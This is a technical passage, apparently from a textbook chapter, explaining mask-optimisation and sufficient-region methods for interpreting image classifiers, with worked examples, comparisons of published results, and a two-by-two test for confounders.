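**Matching the output distribution** means keeping the probabilities of all the classes close to their original values. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $K(m) = \sum_k p_k(x) \ln \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\tilde{x})}$. Suppose the classifier originally gave "horse" a probability of 0.6 and "cow" 0.4. If the masked image raises "horse" to 0.99, the class preservation term is only 0.01, but the divergence is 1.18. If the masked image keeps the original probabilities, the divergence is 0, but the class preservation term rises to 0.51.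 The two terms therefore favour different masks whenever the classifier was unsure.

**Matching internal activations** uses the term $H(m) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d(\phi_\ell(x), \phi_\ell(\tilde{x}))$, where $\phi_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, $d$ measures the distance between two lists, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight of the layer. Without this term, a masked image could produce the right probabilities through features that played no part in the original decision. But a network also detects many things that it doesn't use for the class in question, and matching all its activations favours masks that keep those too.

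### How the weights choose between strategies

Even when the loss has only two terms, the strategy the mask shows can depend on the weight $\lambda$. Suppose the loss is $-\ln p + \lambda A$, and a classifier can recognise a horse photograph by either the animal or a source tag. The numbers below are invented.

| Part kept | Area | Probability of "horse" | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
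| Tag only | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Horse only | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.351 | 0.081 |
| Tag and horse | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.330 | 0.042 |

With λ = 1, the best mask shows only the tag, and a user would probably conclude that the classifier ignores the horse. With λ = 0.1, the best mask shows both, and the change happens at about λ = 0.32. No value of λ makes the horse alone the best choice, even though the classifier recognises it with probability 0.95. So a region can be sufficient for the decision and still never appear in a mask by itself.

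The weights in published examples vary considerably. For one classifier architecture, EfficientNet, Suhail and colleagues set the area weight to 15 for a house finch, 45 for a zucchini and 80 for a window shade. They raised the other weights too, and multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which mask minimises the loss. The area weight was between 2.8 and 3.8 times the class preservation weight for these three pictures, but only about 1.1 times for a jackfruit and a different classifier. The sizes of such masks are a poor basis for comparing classifiers unless the weights are the same.

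### Fixing the area in advance

The difficulty is that a class score, an area and a measure of roughness have no common unit, so there is no natural exchange rate between them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid the trade-off by fixing the area. For each area $a$, their program looks for the mask with the highest class score:

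$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; A(m) = a}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; f_c(\tilde{x})$$

The program builds the smooth masks in the family $\mathcal{M}$ from soft-edged discs, so the loss needs no smoothness term either. The user then looks for the smallest area at which the masked image scores at least as high as the original. Fong and colleagues call the mask with that area an extremal perturbation.

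To hold the area constant, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a template. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the template is eight zeros followed by two ones. A penalty on the squared differences keeps the sorted values close to the template, which also pushes them towards 0 and 1. The penalty still has a weight, but the researchers make it so large that its exact value hardly matters.

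With the invented horse photograph, a user could look through the masks in order of area. The 2% mask would probably show the tag, with the horse appearing in larger masks. The user would learn more from this series than from a single mask made with an arbitrary weight.

Fong and colleagues applied this to VGG16 with mask areas from 5% to 80% of the image. On 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the class score never fell as the mask grew towards the area of the extremal perturbation. This is consistent with the ladybug photograph, in which restoring a few pixels changed the label, because each mask here is the best one found at its size, and another class can still overtake one whose score is rising.

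They also state that any smaller mask would score lower than the extremal one. This holds only for masks in the smooth family, and only if gradient descent has found the best mask at every size, which it can't guarantee. A small tag with sharp edges might need a different kind of mask.

### A network that predicts masks

Searching for a mask separately for every image is slow. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) instead trained a second network, the Explainer, to output a mask for every class in a single pass. They used the classifier's own training images and a loss with terms for class preservation, entropy, area and smoothness. The area term adds a penalty if the mask for a class in the picture is smaller than a set minimum or larger than a set maximum.

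They tested how specific the masks were to each class with a VGG-16 network adapted to PASCAL VOC. The network's average probability for "cat" was 73% on whole pictures of cats, 61% when they kept only the region in the cat mask, and 6% when they kept only the region in the dog mask. With Grad-CAM maps as masks, the figures were 44% for the cat mask and 9% for the dog mask. An older mask-predicting method, adapted to their architecture, gave 73% with the cat mask but also 59% with the dog mask, so its masks hardly distinguished the two classes.

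Stalder and colleagues also compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. For VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, 74.6% of the Explainer's mask matched the outlines, compared with 70.5% for Grad-CAM and 63.9% for extremal perturbations. An empty mask would have scored 66.3%, because most of a typical picture is background. On the COCO dataset, an empty mask scored higher than the Explainer.

This comparison has a more basic problem if the aim is to find decision strategies. A perfect outline of the horse would be the wrong attribution for the Fisher vector classifier that relied on the source tag. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that an attribution should cover only what is relevant to the classifier, which may be less than the whole object.

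Their examples are more useful here. In one picture of a train, the mask included the tracks, as did the maps from the other methods they tried. They attribute this to the many training pictures that show trains on tracks. In a picture of a horse, the mask also covered some bars below the animal, while most of the other methods' maps concentrated on the horse. The classifier may have used the bars, or the Explainer may have made a mistake.

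Such mistakes are hard to identify because of how the Explainer learns. One network produces all the masks, so it may include bars in one picture because they usually helped in other pictures of horses. Stalder and colleagues also trained it with the true labels of the images instead of the classifier's predictions, because they assumed the classifier got nearly all of its training images right. If a classifier often gets its training images wrong, the masks may explain answers it didn't give.

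### Matching the classifier's activations

More recent work again searches for a mask separately for each image, but adds loss terms for the classifier's internal activations. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a small U-Net, a type of network that outputs an image-sized map, from scratch for each image. Because each U-Net is used on only one image, training it is another way of optimising a single mask.

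The experiments used masks to explain a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, comparing its activations at five layers. For a picture of an Entlebucher dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels. For an otter, it kept about 2%, mainly on the face and fur. When the network mislabelled a wooden toilet seat as "paint brush", the mask kept mostly the decorative print on the seat. When it mislabelled a stinkhorn mushroom as "goldfish", the mask included parts of the background.

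EXP-CAM uses the same approach with more classifiers. Its full loss has seven terms: class preservation, output matching, activation matching, area, binarisation, total variation and robustness. For the robustness term, the program fills the hidden area with random noise and measures $-\ln p_y$ again. This should prevent a mask from working with only one particular fill.

The masks in EXP-CAM often raise the classifier's confidence. It rose from 0.26 to 0.53 for the Entlebucher, from 0.59 to 0.89 for the zucchini and from 0.22 to 0.78 for the window shade, where the mask removed a bird in the foreground. Suhail and colleagues attribute the Entlebucher's increase to the removal of irrelevant background.

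That may be right, especially for the bird, which could have been evidence for another class. But the output-matching term is meant to reproduce the original decision, and a mask that doubles the confidence does not do that. In the examples where they list the weights, the class preservation term, which rewards any increase in confidence whatever the cause, had at least three times the weight of the output-matching term. The program may therefore have found an image that scores higher than the original, rather than the region that decided the original classification. Kelly and Chockler's wash basin had the opposite problem, because its sufficient region kept the label but almost none of the confidence.

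*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) applies this loss to microscope images of breast tissue, images of skin lesions, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Training the U-Net takes a few seconds per image. The paper weights activation matching, the penalties on the mask and robustness 10:100:10 for the tissue images and 10:150:20 for the skin lesions. Average confidence rose from 85% to 96% on the tissue images and from 75% to 93% on the skin lesions.

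On skin lesions, the masks followed the lesion's border much more closely than Grad-CAM did. Suhail and colleagues conclude that their masks isolate only the pixels that matter for the decision. However, the same loss with a weaker area penalty also produces neat outlines of whole dogs, so a neat outline may come partly from the smoothness and binarisation terms. In a brain scan without a tumour, the mask kept the brain's outer boundary and its centre. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that their Alzheimer's networks used the outer boundary, but nobody has tested whether this tumour classifier does.

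### Training the classifier together with the mask

All these methods run the classifier on masked images, which it was not trained on. One solution is to include such images in training. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask generator and a ResNet-18 classifier together. The classifier learns from both the whole image and the masked one, and a further loss term keeps its internal representations of the two similar.

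They fill the hidden parts with noise with the same average and spread as the image's pixels. To address the dimming problem, they fit a beta distribution to the mask values and penalise its distance from a target distribution with most of its values near 0 or 1. This replaces a direct penalty on the area.

The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 and of the jointly trained classifier.

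| Images | Ordinary classifier | Joint training, whole image | Joint training, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| Lung scans | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain scans | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet objects on new backgrounds | 57.2% | 57.3% | 60.0% |

The last row suggests that the masks removed some misleading background, but they were not small. Their average value on ImageNet was about 0.5, compared with about 0.29 for the target distribution. On abdominal ultrasound images, removing the black area around the scan was enough to satisfy the sparsity term, so the masks often kept most of the scan.

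Formby and colleagues also trained versions on CIFAR-100 without some of the loss terms. Without the sparsity term, accuracy on masked images was 74.9%, compared with 67.2% for the full loss, but the masks were almost uniformly white, so they were useless as explanations. Leaving out the smoothness term changed accuracy very little but made the masks noisier.

The advantage of this design is that the masked prediction depends only on what the classifier receives. But the mask generator takes the whole picture as input, so the shape of the mask could in principle pass on information. More importantly, the method produces a new classifier, so a hospital can't use it to find out which evidence its existing classifier uses.

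The mask may not even explain the new classifier's answer to the whole image. To check this, Formby and colleagues restored the pixels of 500 images in the order given by the mask and averaged the probability of the class over the steps. The average, where higher is better, was 57.5%, compared with 57.2% for an order based on occlusion. When they removed pixels instead, where lower is better, the averages were 16.0% for the mask and 18.7% for occlusion. The masks therefore did about as well as a much simpler method, or slightly better. Formby and colleagues say the masks show sufficient evidence for a prediction, but don't claim that they show everything the classifier used.

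### Masks that create their own evidence

An optimiser will exploit any weakness in the classifier that lowers the loss. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial patterns, which are small and often meaningless changes to an image that alter the answer, and a mask with thousands of free values can produce one. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that was supposed to delete a cup but drew fine swirls along its rim, and another that was supposed to remove a pole but added sharp artefacts to the sky. In both cases, the network stopped giving the right answer for a reason that had little to do with how it normally recognises the object.

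To reduce the problem, they optimised a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarged it, added a total variation penalty, and shifted the image slightly at random during the search, so that a pattern that worked only in one exact position would fail. They also preferred to blur the masked area, since filling it with a plain colour or noise creates sharp contrasts more easily.

These measures probably work well against fine patterns, because a coarse, smooth mask has too little detail to form swirls. The mask can still select an unusual combination of real regions, though, and an increase in confidence doesn't show whether this has happened.

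### Choosing the fill

Whether a region is sufficient also depends on what replaces the rest of the image. In the aeroplane example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, the network used smooth blue bands along the edges of the picture. Blurring barely changes these bands, so a preservation mask could leave them out and the network could still use them. Filling with noise would remove the bands, so the mask would have to keep them if the network needed them.

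No fill is neutral in every picture. Black can look like a shadow, and grey can look like fog or a road. A network that fills gaps with plausible content produces more natural pictures, but Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, avoid such networks because if the network can restore a relevant part from its surroundings, the mask may hide that part without raising the loss. In a picture of a train, for example, the network might paint hidden tracks back in.

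A practical response is to test a mask with fills that the program did not use to find it. Fong and Vedaldi found deletion masks with blur, simplified them to black-and-white shapes, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images with blur, a constant colour and noise. All three quickly lowered the class probability. This is good evidence that, on average, the masks covered regions that mattered and their effect didn't depend only on the blur. An average over 5,000 images could still conceal a few exceptions like the aeroplane pictures, and a deletion test can't show that the region is sufficient by itself. The random noise in EXP-CAM's robustness term addresses sufficiency more directly, but noise is only one family of fills.

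Even if a test succeeds with several fills, the objection remains that masked images look unlike anything in the training data, because all the fills may be unfamiliar to the classifier. It seems best to treat the result as a description of how the classifier behaves under certain changes, and to trust it more when those changes are more varied and realistic.

### What smooth masks hide

A smooth mask protects against adversarial patterns but loses detail. Over a source tag, it would show where the tag is but not whether the classifier uses the letters, their colour or the plain strip behind them. With a harp in front of a child, it would not show whether the classifier uses the strings or the child, because both occupy the same part of the picture.

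Kolek and colleagues address this with ShearletX, which masks the image's shearlet transform instead of its pixels. The transform expresses the image as a sum of small, elongated wave patterns, each with its own position, size and direction. Many of them correspond to edges. ShearletX finds a mask for the strengths of these patterns, then rebuilds the image from what remains, so it can keep the strings of the harp and remove the child behind them. The loss rewards a high class probability and penalises both the number of patterns kept and the total brightness of the rebuilt image, but has no smoothness term.

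Kolek and colleagues prove that, even without the term meant to prevent adversarial patterns, masking the shearlets of an idealised continuous image can't create new edges. Real images consist of pixels, so they also measured the number of new edges in 500 ImageNet pictures, relative to the number in the original. Smooth masks produced almost none and ShearletX slightly more, while pixel masks without a smoothness constraint produced far more. In one picture of a barn, an unconstrained mask created an artificial barn.

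ShearletX also kept more of the class probability for the amount of image information it retained, though it takes about five times as long as a smooth mask. Its pictures need some care to interpret because it can change colours that the classification doesn't depend on. It can also choose which existing edges to keep, although it can't draw new ones. In a picture of clothes hangers that a network had mislabelled as a crab, ShearletX isolated a crab-like shape. The network had made this error before any masking, so the shape is a plausible explanation, but the optimisation also favoured whatever most resembled a crab.

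For images with a known structure, a more specialised constraint may be enough. In *SSplain*, Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) study an eye disease of premature babies, which doctors recognise by wide and twisted blood vessels in the retina. They object that extremal perturbations break the vessels into disconnected pieces. Their method sets a hard limit on how many pixels the mask may keep, here half of the vessel pixels, and penalises total variation during the search. It alternates between improving the mask and setting all but its highest values to zero. The images show only the vessels on a black background, so black is a more natural fill for the removed pixels than it usually is. The masks selected wider and more twisted vessels than the other methods did, although the loss has no term for either property.

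### From masks to a strategy

Like an attribution map, a mask describes only one decision about one image. A mask that includes a tag doesn't show how often the classifier relies on tags. The classifier may also rely on a tag that the mask leaves out, since the same image may have other valid masks. Finding a decision strategy requires computing masks for many images with the same loss, weights and fill, and then looking for what they have in common.

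The last step is the hardest, because a mask shows only a location. Fong and Vedaldi's masks for animals seemed to cover faces more than feet. They tested this on 3,558 pictures from 76 animal classes in which people had marked the positions of eyes and feet. In every class, the deletion masks removed more at the eyes than at the feet on average. The difference was large for tigers and very small for bison, so the importance of the face varies by class. The masks were coarse, so the result may be about faces in general rather than eyes. The test also required a prior guess about faces and feet, and labels for both.

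Fong and colleagues combine masks without such labels. They apply the mask to the channels of an intermediate layer, so that each value keeps or removes one channel across the whole picture. In GoogLeNet, they searched for the smallest subset of the layer's 528 channels that preserved the class score, and for one picture 25 were enough. They then averaged the masks of all the validation images in a class to find the channel that the masks kept most often. Like PCX, this method can match a feature in different positions. But the average doesn't show whether two channels belong to separate strategies, each used for half the images, or to one strategy that uses both. Clustering the masks could distinguish these cases, but it would have the same difficulties with settings and small groups as SpRAy.

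A pattern suggested by masks needs to be tested on the images themselves. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered a spoon, although they had expected the jar of sauce to matter more. They hid each object in turn and found that hiding the spoon lowered the score more. They then looked through some of the ImageNet pictures in the class, which appeared to contain more spoons than jars, so the network may rely on spoons in other pictures too. To establish how widely it does, they would have had to repeat the edit across the class, because they had tested only one picture.

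## Images with more than one sufficient region

An optimised mask shows one region that supports the classifier's answer, but the classifier may not need that region. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives an example in which a small part of a photograph of a school bus was enough for the network to give a confident answer. The network was still confident when the researchers hid that part and kept the rest, so the rest must have contained another sufficient region.

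A search may miss the region that matters most to a user. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) shows a picture of a tennis player that the network ResNet-50 labels "racket". Two sufficient regions contained part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third contained part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25.

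### Beam search on a grid

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tried to find as many sufficient regions as possible in each image. They divided the image $x$ into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and defined a minimal sufficient region for class $c$ as a set of patches $N$ with

$$p_c(N) \ge 0.9\, p_c(x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_c(n) < 0.9\, p_c(x) \text{ for every smaller part } n \subset N$$

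If the classifier gives the whole image a probability of 0.8, the region has to reach 0.72 and no smaller part of it can. The definition doesn't require $c$ to be the top class. If the whole image gets only 0.4, a region with 0.36 qualifies even if another class gets 0.5.

The 49 patches have about 560 trillion possible combinations, far too many to test. Beam search therefore keeps only a fixed number $w$ of promising combinations at a time:

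1. Compute a heatmap and start with the $w$ highest-scoring patches, each as a region of its own.
2. Extend each region in 15 ways, each time adding one of the 15 highest-scoring patches it doesn't already contain.
3. Run the classifier on all $15w$ candidates, with the other patches blacked out or blurred, and keep the $w$ candidates with the highest probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the regions reach the 90% threshold.

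With $w = 15$, the search took 28 seconds per image on average, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM. The search can still miss regions, because a patch with a low heatmap score may never enter a candidate. Stopping at the threshold also doesn't guarantee that a region is minimal, since a later patch can make an earlier one unnecessary.

### How many regions the searches found

On 5,000 ImageNet images, about 80% had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, or a fifth of the picture. At that size, Grad-CAM and an optimised mask each explained only about 50%. About 30% of the images had more than one sufficient region if two regions could share one patch. When Shitole and colleagues allowed no overlap, their widest search found one region in 79% of images, two in 15% and three or four in 3%. (They also report an average of 1.87 regions per image without overlap, which is hard to reconcile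 with these percentages.)

These results come from two older networks. Most are from VGGNet (2014), and the rest are from ResNet-50 (2015), for which the search found slightly fewer regions.

The count also depends on the search and on how much confidence a region must preserve. Chockler and colleagues' program, MULTEX, doesn't use a fixed grid. It first estimates each pixel's responsibility for the decision. Roughly, a pixel that can change the answer only together with nine others has a responsibility of 1/10. The program then shows the classifier only the part of the image inside a small, randomly placed circle. If the original label doesn't appear, the program enlarges the circle, and if that fails, it moves the circle towards pixels with more responsibility. Once the label appears, the program removes the pixels that aren't needed to keep it.

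MULTEX and beam search were compared on ResNet-50 using 3,923 ImageNet images, with no overlap allowed between regions. When each region had to keep 90% of the original confidence, MULTEX found more than one sufficient region in 48% of images, and beam search did in 30%. When a region only had to receive the same label, at any confidence, MULTEX found more than one in 92% of images.

In principle, an image can have very many minimal sufficient regions. Suppose all 4 patches of an image are green, and a classifier answers "green" if at least 2 are. Any 2 patches then form a minimal sufficient region, so the image has 6. Chockler and colleagues prove that an image with $n$ parts can have at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ such regions, which is about 63 trillion for 49 patches.

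### Structured attention graphs

A long list of regions is hard for a person to use, so Shitole and colleagues select three that overlap as little as possible and draw them in a structured attention graph. The graph shows each region at the top with its probability, and below it the versions with one patch removed, then two, and so on until the probability falls below 40%. A large drop means the missing patch was important in combination with the others.

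In one example, VGGNet labelled a picture of a seashore "shopping cart" because of a fence that looked like one. The graph showed a probability of over 83% for this label from the fence and its reflection together, but 52% from the fence alone. The reflection added to the evidence for the label, although it was not enough by itself.

To test the graphs, the researchers asked 60 students ten questions each. Every question showed two versions of a picture with different parts hidden, and the student had to predict which one the network would give the higher probability for the original label. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers. Those with heatmaps from Grad-CAM averaged 5.3, and those with heatmaps from I-GOS, a mask optimisation method, averaged 5.4, both little better than guessing.

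Whether the graph helped users depended on how it was displayed. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, an earlier version did not help users, who spent much of their time matching patches by eye. The successful version highlighted the parts of the graph that resembled the two options, but users still took about 70% longer with it than with heatmaps.

The questions suited the graph because they were about the effect of hiding patches, which the graph shows. The study therefore shows that people can use a graph to predict decisions about that image, but not that they can find a strategy that applies to a whole class. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) works towards finding such strategies. It keeps the beam search and the 90% threshold but replaces the square patches with superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring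 pixels.

### Compositional and disjunctive behaviour

Two networks can both recognise a partly hidden bird for different reasons. One may combine evidence from many parts, so that losing a few lowers its confidence only slightly. The other may need only a few parts but accept any of several combinations. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) call the first behaviour compositional and the second disjunctive in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*.

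To measure the difference, they ran a beam search of width 5 on 5,000 ImageNet images for each of 13 networks, with blur as the fill. They then removed patches from each sufficient region and counted the smaller parts that still had at least half the original probability. The table shows averages, and the counts of regions and smaller parts are per image.

| Network | Sufficient regions | Patches per region | Smaller parts with at least half the probability |
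|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C1 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 592 |
| ResNet50-C2 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ResNet50-D | 9.9 | 6.0 | 332 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| PiT-S | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3,862 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| PiT-S, distilled | 10.1 | 5.9 | 334 |
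| LeViT-256, distilled | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

The first five are convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-T is also convolutional but uses some design choices from transformers, and the rest are transformers. The ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt-T behaved more compositionally, while the other convolutional networks behaved more disjunctively.

Distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating another network's outputs, made transformers more like convolutional networks. The network being imitated was itself convolutional. The distilled version of DeiT-S had more sufficient regions than the ordinary version, and those regions were smaller. It also had about a fifth as many smaller parts that kept half the probability.

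Part of this difference comes from region size. A region of eight patches has 254 smaller parts, while a region of six has only 62, so larger regions raise the count even if the network tolerates missing patches equally well. But size can't explain the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues also trained variants of ConvNeXt-T that differed in how they normalise, or rescale, their activations. The regions averaged 6.6 patches with layer normalisation, which rescales across channels, and 6.5 with batch normalisation, which treats each channel separately, yet the count fell from 3,090 to 673. The count for a variant of Swin-T fell by a similar proportion.

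Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the decision. They had expected the choice between convolution and attention, the operation that characterises transformers, to matter more.

The choice of fill affects the counts considerably. With grey instead of blur, the count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T. Both were still well above ResNet50, at 234, but the difference between the groups was much smaller.

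### Showing one network's region to another

Two networks with similar counts may still use different features. Jiang and colleagues investigated this with cross-testing. They computed a heatmap for one network, started with a blurred image, and restored its pixels in the order of importance given by the heatmap. At each step, they recorded the probability that a second network assigned to the class. The score is the average of these probabilities, rescaled so that 0 corresponds to the blurred image and 1 to the whole image.

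| Heatmap computed for | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

VGG19's regions worked fairly well for ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T's regions worked much less well for VGG19. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older networks use fewer features, and that newer networks use most of these plus others. Another possibility is that VGG19 handles partly blurred images less well unless the visible part happens to suit it.

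Distillation from a convolutional network again had an effect. Heatmaps from the distilled DeiT-S worked better for all three networks than heatmaps from the ordinary DeiT-S, and the improvement was largest for VGG19.

A high score shows that the second network can recognise the class from the region, but not that it relies on that region when given the whole image. Two networks might each be able to recognise the class from either a horse or a source tag. A heatmap that has the horse restored first would then score well on both, even if one of them normally depended more on the tag.

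### Formal definitions

So far, "sufficient" has meant either keeping the label or keeping 90% of the confidence. Kelly and Chockler separate the two. If $F$ gives an image's label, a region $S$ of image $x$ is sufficient when showing only $S$ keeps the label, $F(x_S) = F(x)$, and necessary when hiding only $S$ changes it, $F(x_{\setminus S}) \ne F(x)$. A region that meets both conditions is complete. All three kinds must be minimal, and a user can add a confidence requirement, such as requiring a sufficient region to keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence.

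These definitions are harder to work with because classifiers aren't monotonic, meaning that restoring more of the image can take away the right label after a region has produced it. In the ladybug photograph, 20 added pixels changed the label to a newt. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which the label must stay the same whichever of the other pixels are visible, so the ladybug region doesn't qualify.

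In a monotonic classifier, every sufficient region shares at least one pixel with every necessary region. If they had no pixel in common, hiding the necessary region would leave the sufficient one visible, so the label would have to both change and stay the same. Without monotonicity, this argument fails for ordinary sufficient regions, so a search for one kind of region may find no part of the other.

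Checking the definitions exactly is computationally intractable, so the researchers use an approximation. Their program ranks the pixels by responsibility, then adds them one by one to a blank image while removing them from the original. It stops when the classifier gives the right label to the first image and no longer gives it to the second. This took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet-50.

The label a classifier gives after a complete region is hidden can be informative. When the program hid such a region around the muzzle of a colobus monkey, ResNet-50 changed its label to "guenon", another monkey. The network apparently used the muzzle to distinguish the two species, and the rest of the picture was enough for it to recognise a monkey. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the definitions of sufficient and complete regions to medical images.

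### Concepts in place of pixels

Finding a minimal set of pixels still leaves open what those pixels represent. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of concepts instead. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to find a direction in activation space for each word in a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words, such as "harbour" and "forest". They erase a concept by removing its direction from the classifier's activations. A set of concepts is sufficient if the label stays the same when all the others are erased, and necessary if erasing the set changes the label.

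Testing whether a set is sufficient in every context would require trying every combination of the other concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the last part of the network is monotonic with respect to concepts, so a single run is enough. They support this assumption with experiments, and the ladybug example refutes only the corresponding assumption about pixels.

Each image often had hundreds of sufficient sets. In one test on correctly classified cars, a ResNet18 averaged 548 per image. But the same sets recurred across images, and in most of the cases studied, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every image. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets did. Because the sets are shared across images, the method comes closer to finding decision strategies than a search that treats every image separately.

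Some of the sets are plausible strategies, such as "harbour" for ships. Others are odd, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the most common explanations for farmland when CLIP itself classified satellite pictures. The classifier may be using irrelevant evidence, or the direction for a word may capture something other than the word's meaning. One of the three erasure methods also leaves in the activations anything the vocabulary doesn't cover, which can still support the label. With that method, "harbour" might be sufficient only in combination with features the vocabulary has no word for.

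### Regions that mean nothing to people

Sufficient regions can also look like random specks. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) define "overinterpretation" as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in pixels that a person would find meaningless. They started with whole CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels were left. Four people who tried to classify 100 such images got 19% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

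The table shows how ResNet18 networks did.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Whole | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The second row alone could reflect a quirk of one network. The visible pixels are unmodified, but hiding the other 95% creates a new pattern, and the selected pixels may form patterns that happen to trigger the right answer. The pixels selected for one ResNet18 were of little use to other networks trained on whole images. Even a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified just 26% of the masked images correctly.

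Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These networks did so well on test images that the researchers conclude the pixels contain real statistical signals in the dataset, which a classifier can learn without understanding the objects.

This conclusion is probably right, but the 95% figure overstates the evidence for it. The first network chose the pixels in both the training and test images based on its own predicted class, so their positions may reveal its prediction, and a new network could learn to use them. The positions of randomly selected pixels can't reveal that prediction, yet random selection still allowed 51% accuracy, about five times the rate of guessing. So a few scattered pixels do contain a good deal of information about the class.

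On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the border. They were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table in an image of a pizza, and included bamboo in an image of a giant panda. These features are recognisable, and bamboo could well be a confounder.

The size of the sufficient region may indicate how reliable a decision is. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller sufficient regions than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. Averaging several networks increased both region size and accuracy. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) similarly finds that the size of a model's sufficient regions seems to indicate how robust it is to unusual images, at least the mostly masked ones that such searches produce.

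A method that favours neat, recognisable regions could hide this kind of evidence. But a region that looks meaningless is hard to act on, because nobody knows what to remove from the data. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a case where the region was readable. A network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays diagnosed some patients with COVID-19 from a printed character in the corner, even when the chest was blurred. The researchers removed such characters from the data, and networks trained on the cleaned images generalised significantly better.

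## Testing a suspected strategy by changing the image

A printed character on an X-ray is easy to erase or paste onto another image, so a researcher can test whether a classifier relies on it. Heatmaps and clusters only suggest what to test. An optimised mask also changes the image, but the program selects the change because it produces the desired answer on that one image. In a proper test, the researcher chooses an edit beforehand, applies it to many images and measures how the classifier's answers change.

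Such a test can show that a heatmap is misleading. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) examined a network that detects tennis rackets in photographs from COCO. For one picture, the heatmap suggested that the network ignored the player. But the network no longer detected the racket when they removed the player, and it still detected one when they removed the racket instead. Hiding the people changed the network's answer in 63% of all pictures with both a racket and people.

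### The two-by-two test

Removing the confounder from pictures of the object is only half of the test. The full version compares four kinds of image: with both the object and the confounder, with only one of them, and with neither. Let $s_{11}$, $s_{10}$, $s_{01}$ and $s_{00}$ be the average class scores, where the first digit records whether the object is present and the second whether the confounder is. The main effect of the confounder is the average change it causes, and the interaction is how much that change depends on the object:

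$$\text{main effect} = \frac{(s_{11} - s_{10}) + (s_{01} - s_{00})}{2}, \qquad \text{interaction} = (s_{11} - s_{10}) - (s_{01} - s_{00})$$

The table gives invented scores for "horse" from three classifiers.

| Classifier | Horse and tag | Horse only | Tag only | Neither | Effect of horse | Effect of tag | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
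| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −8 |

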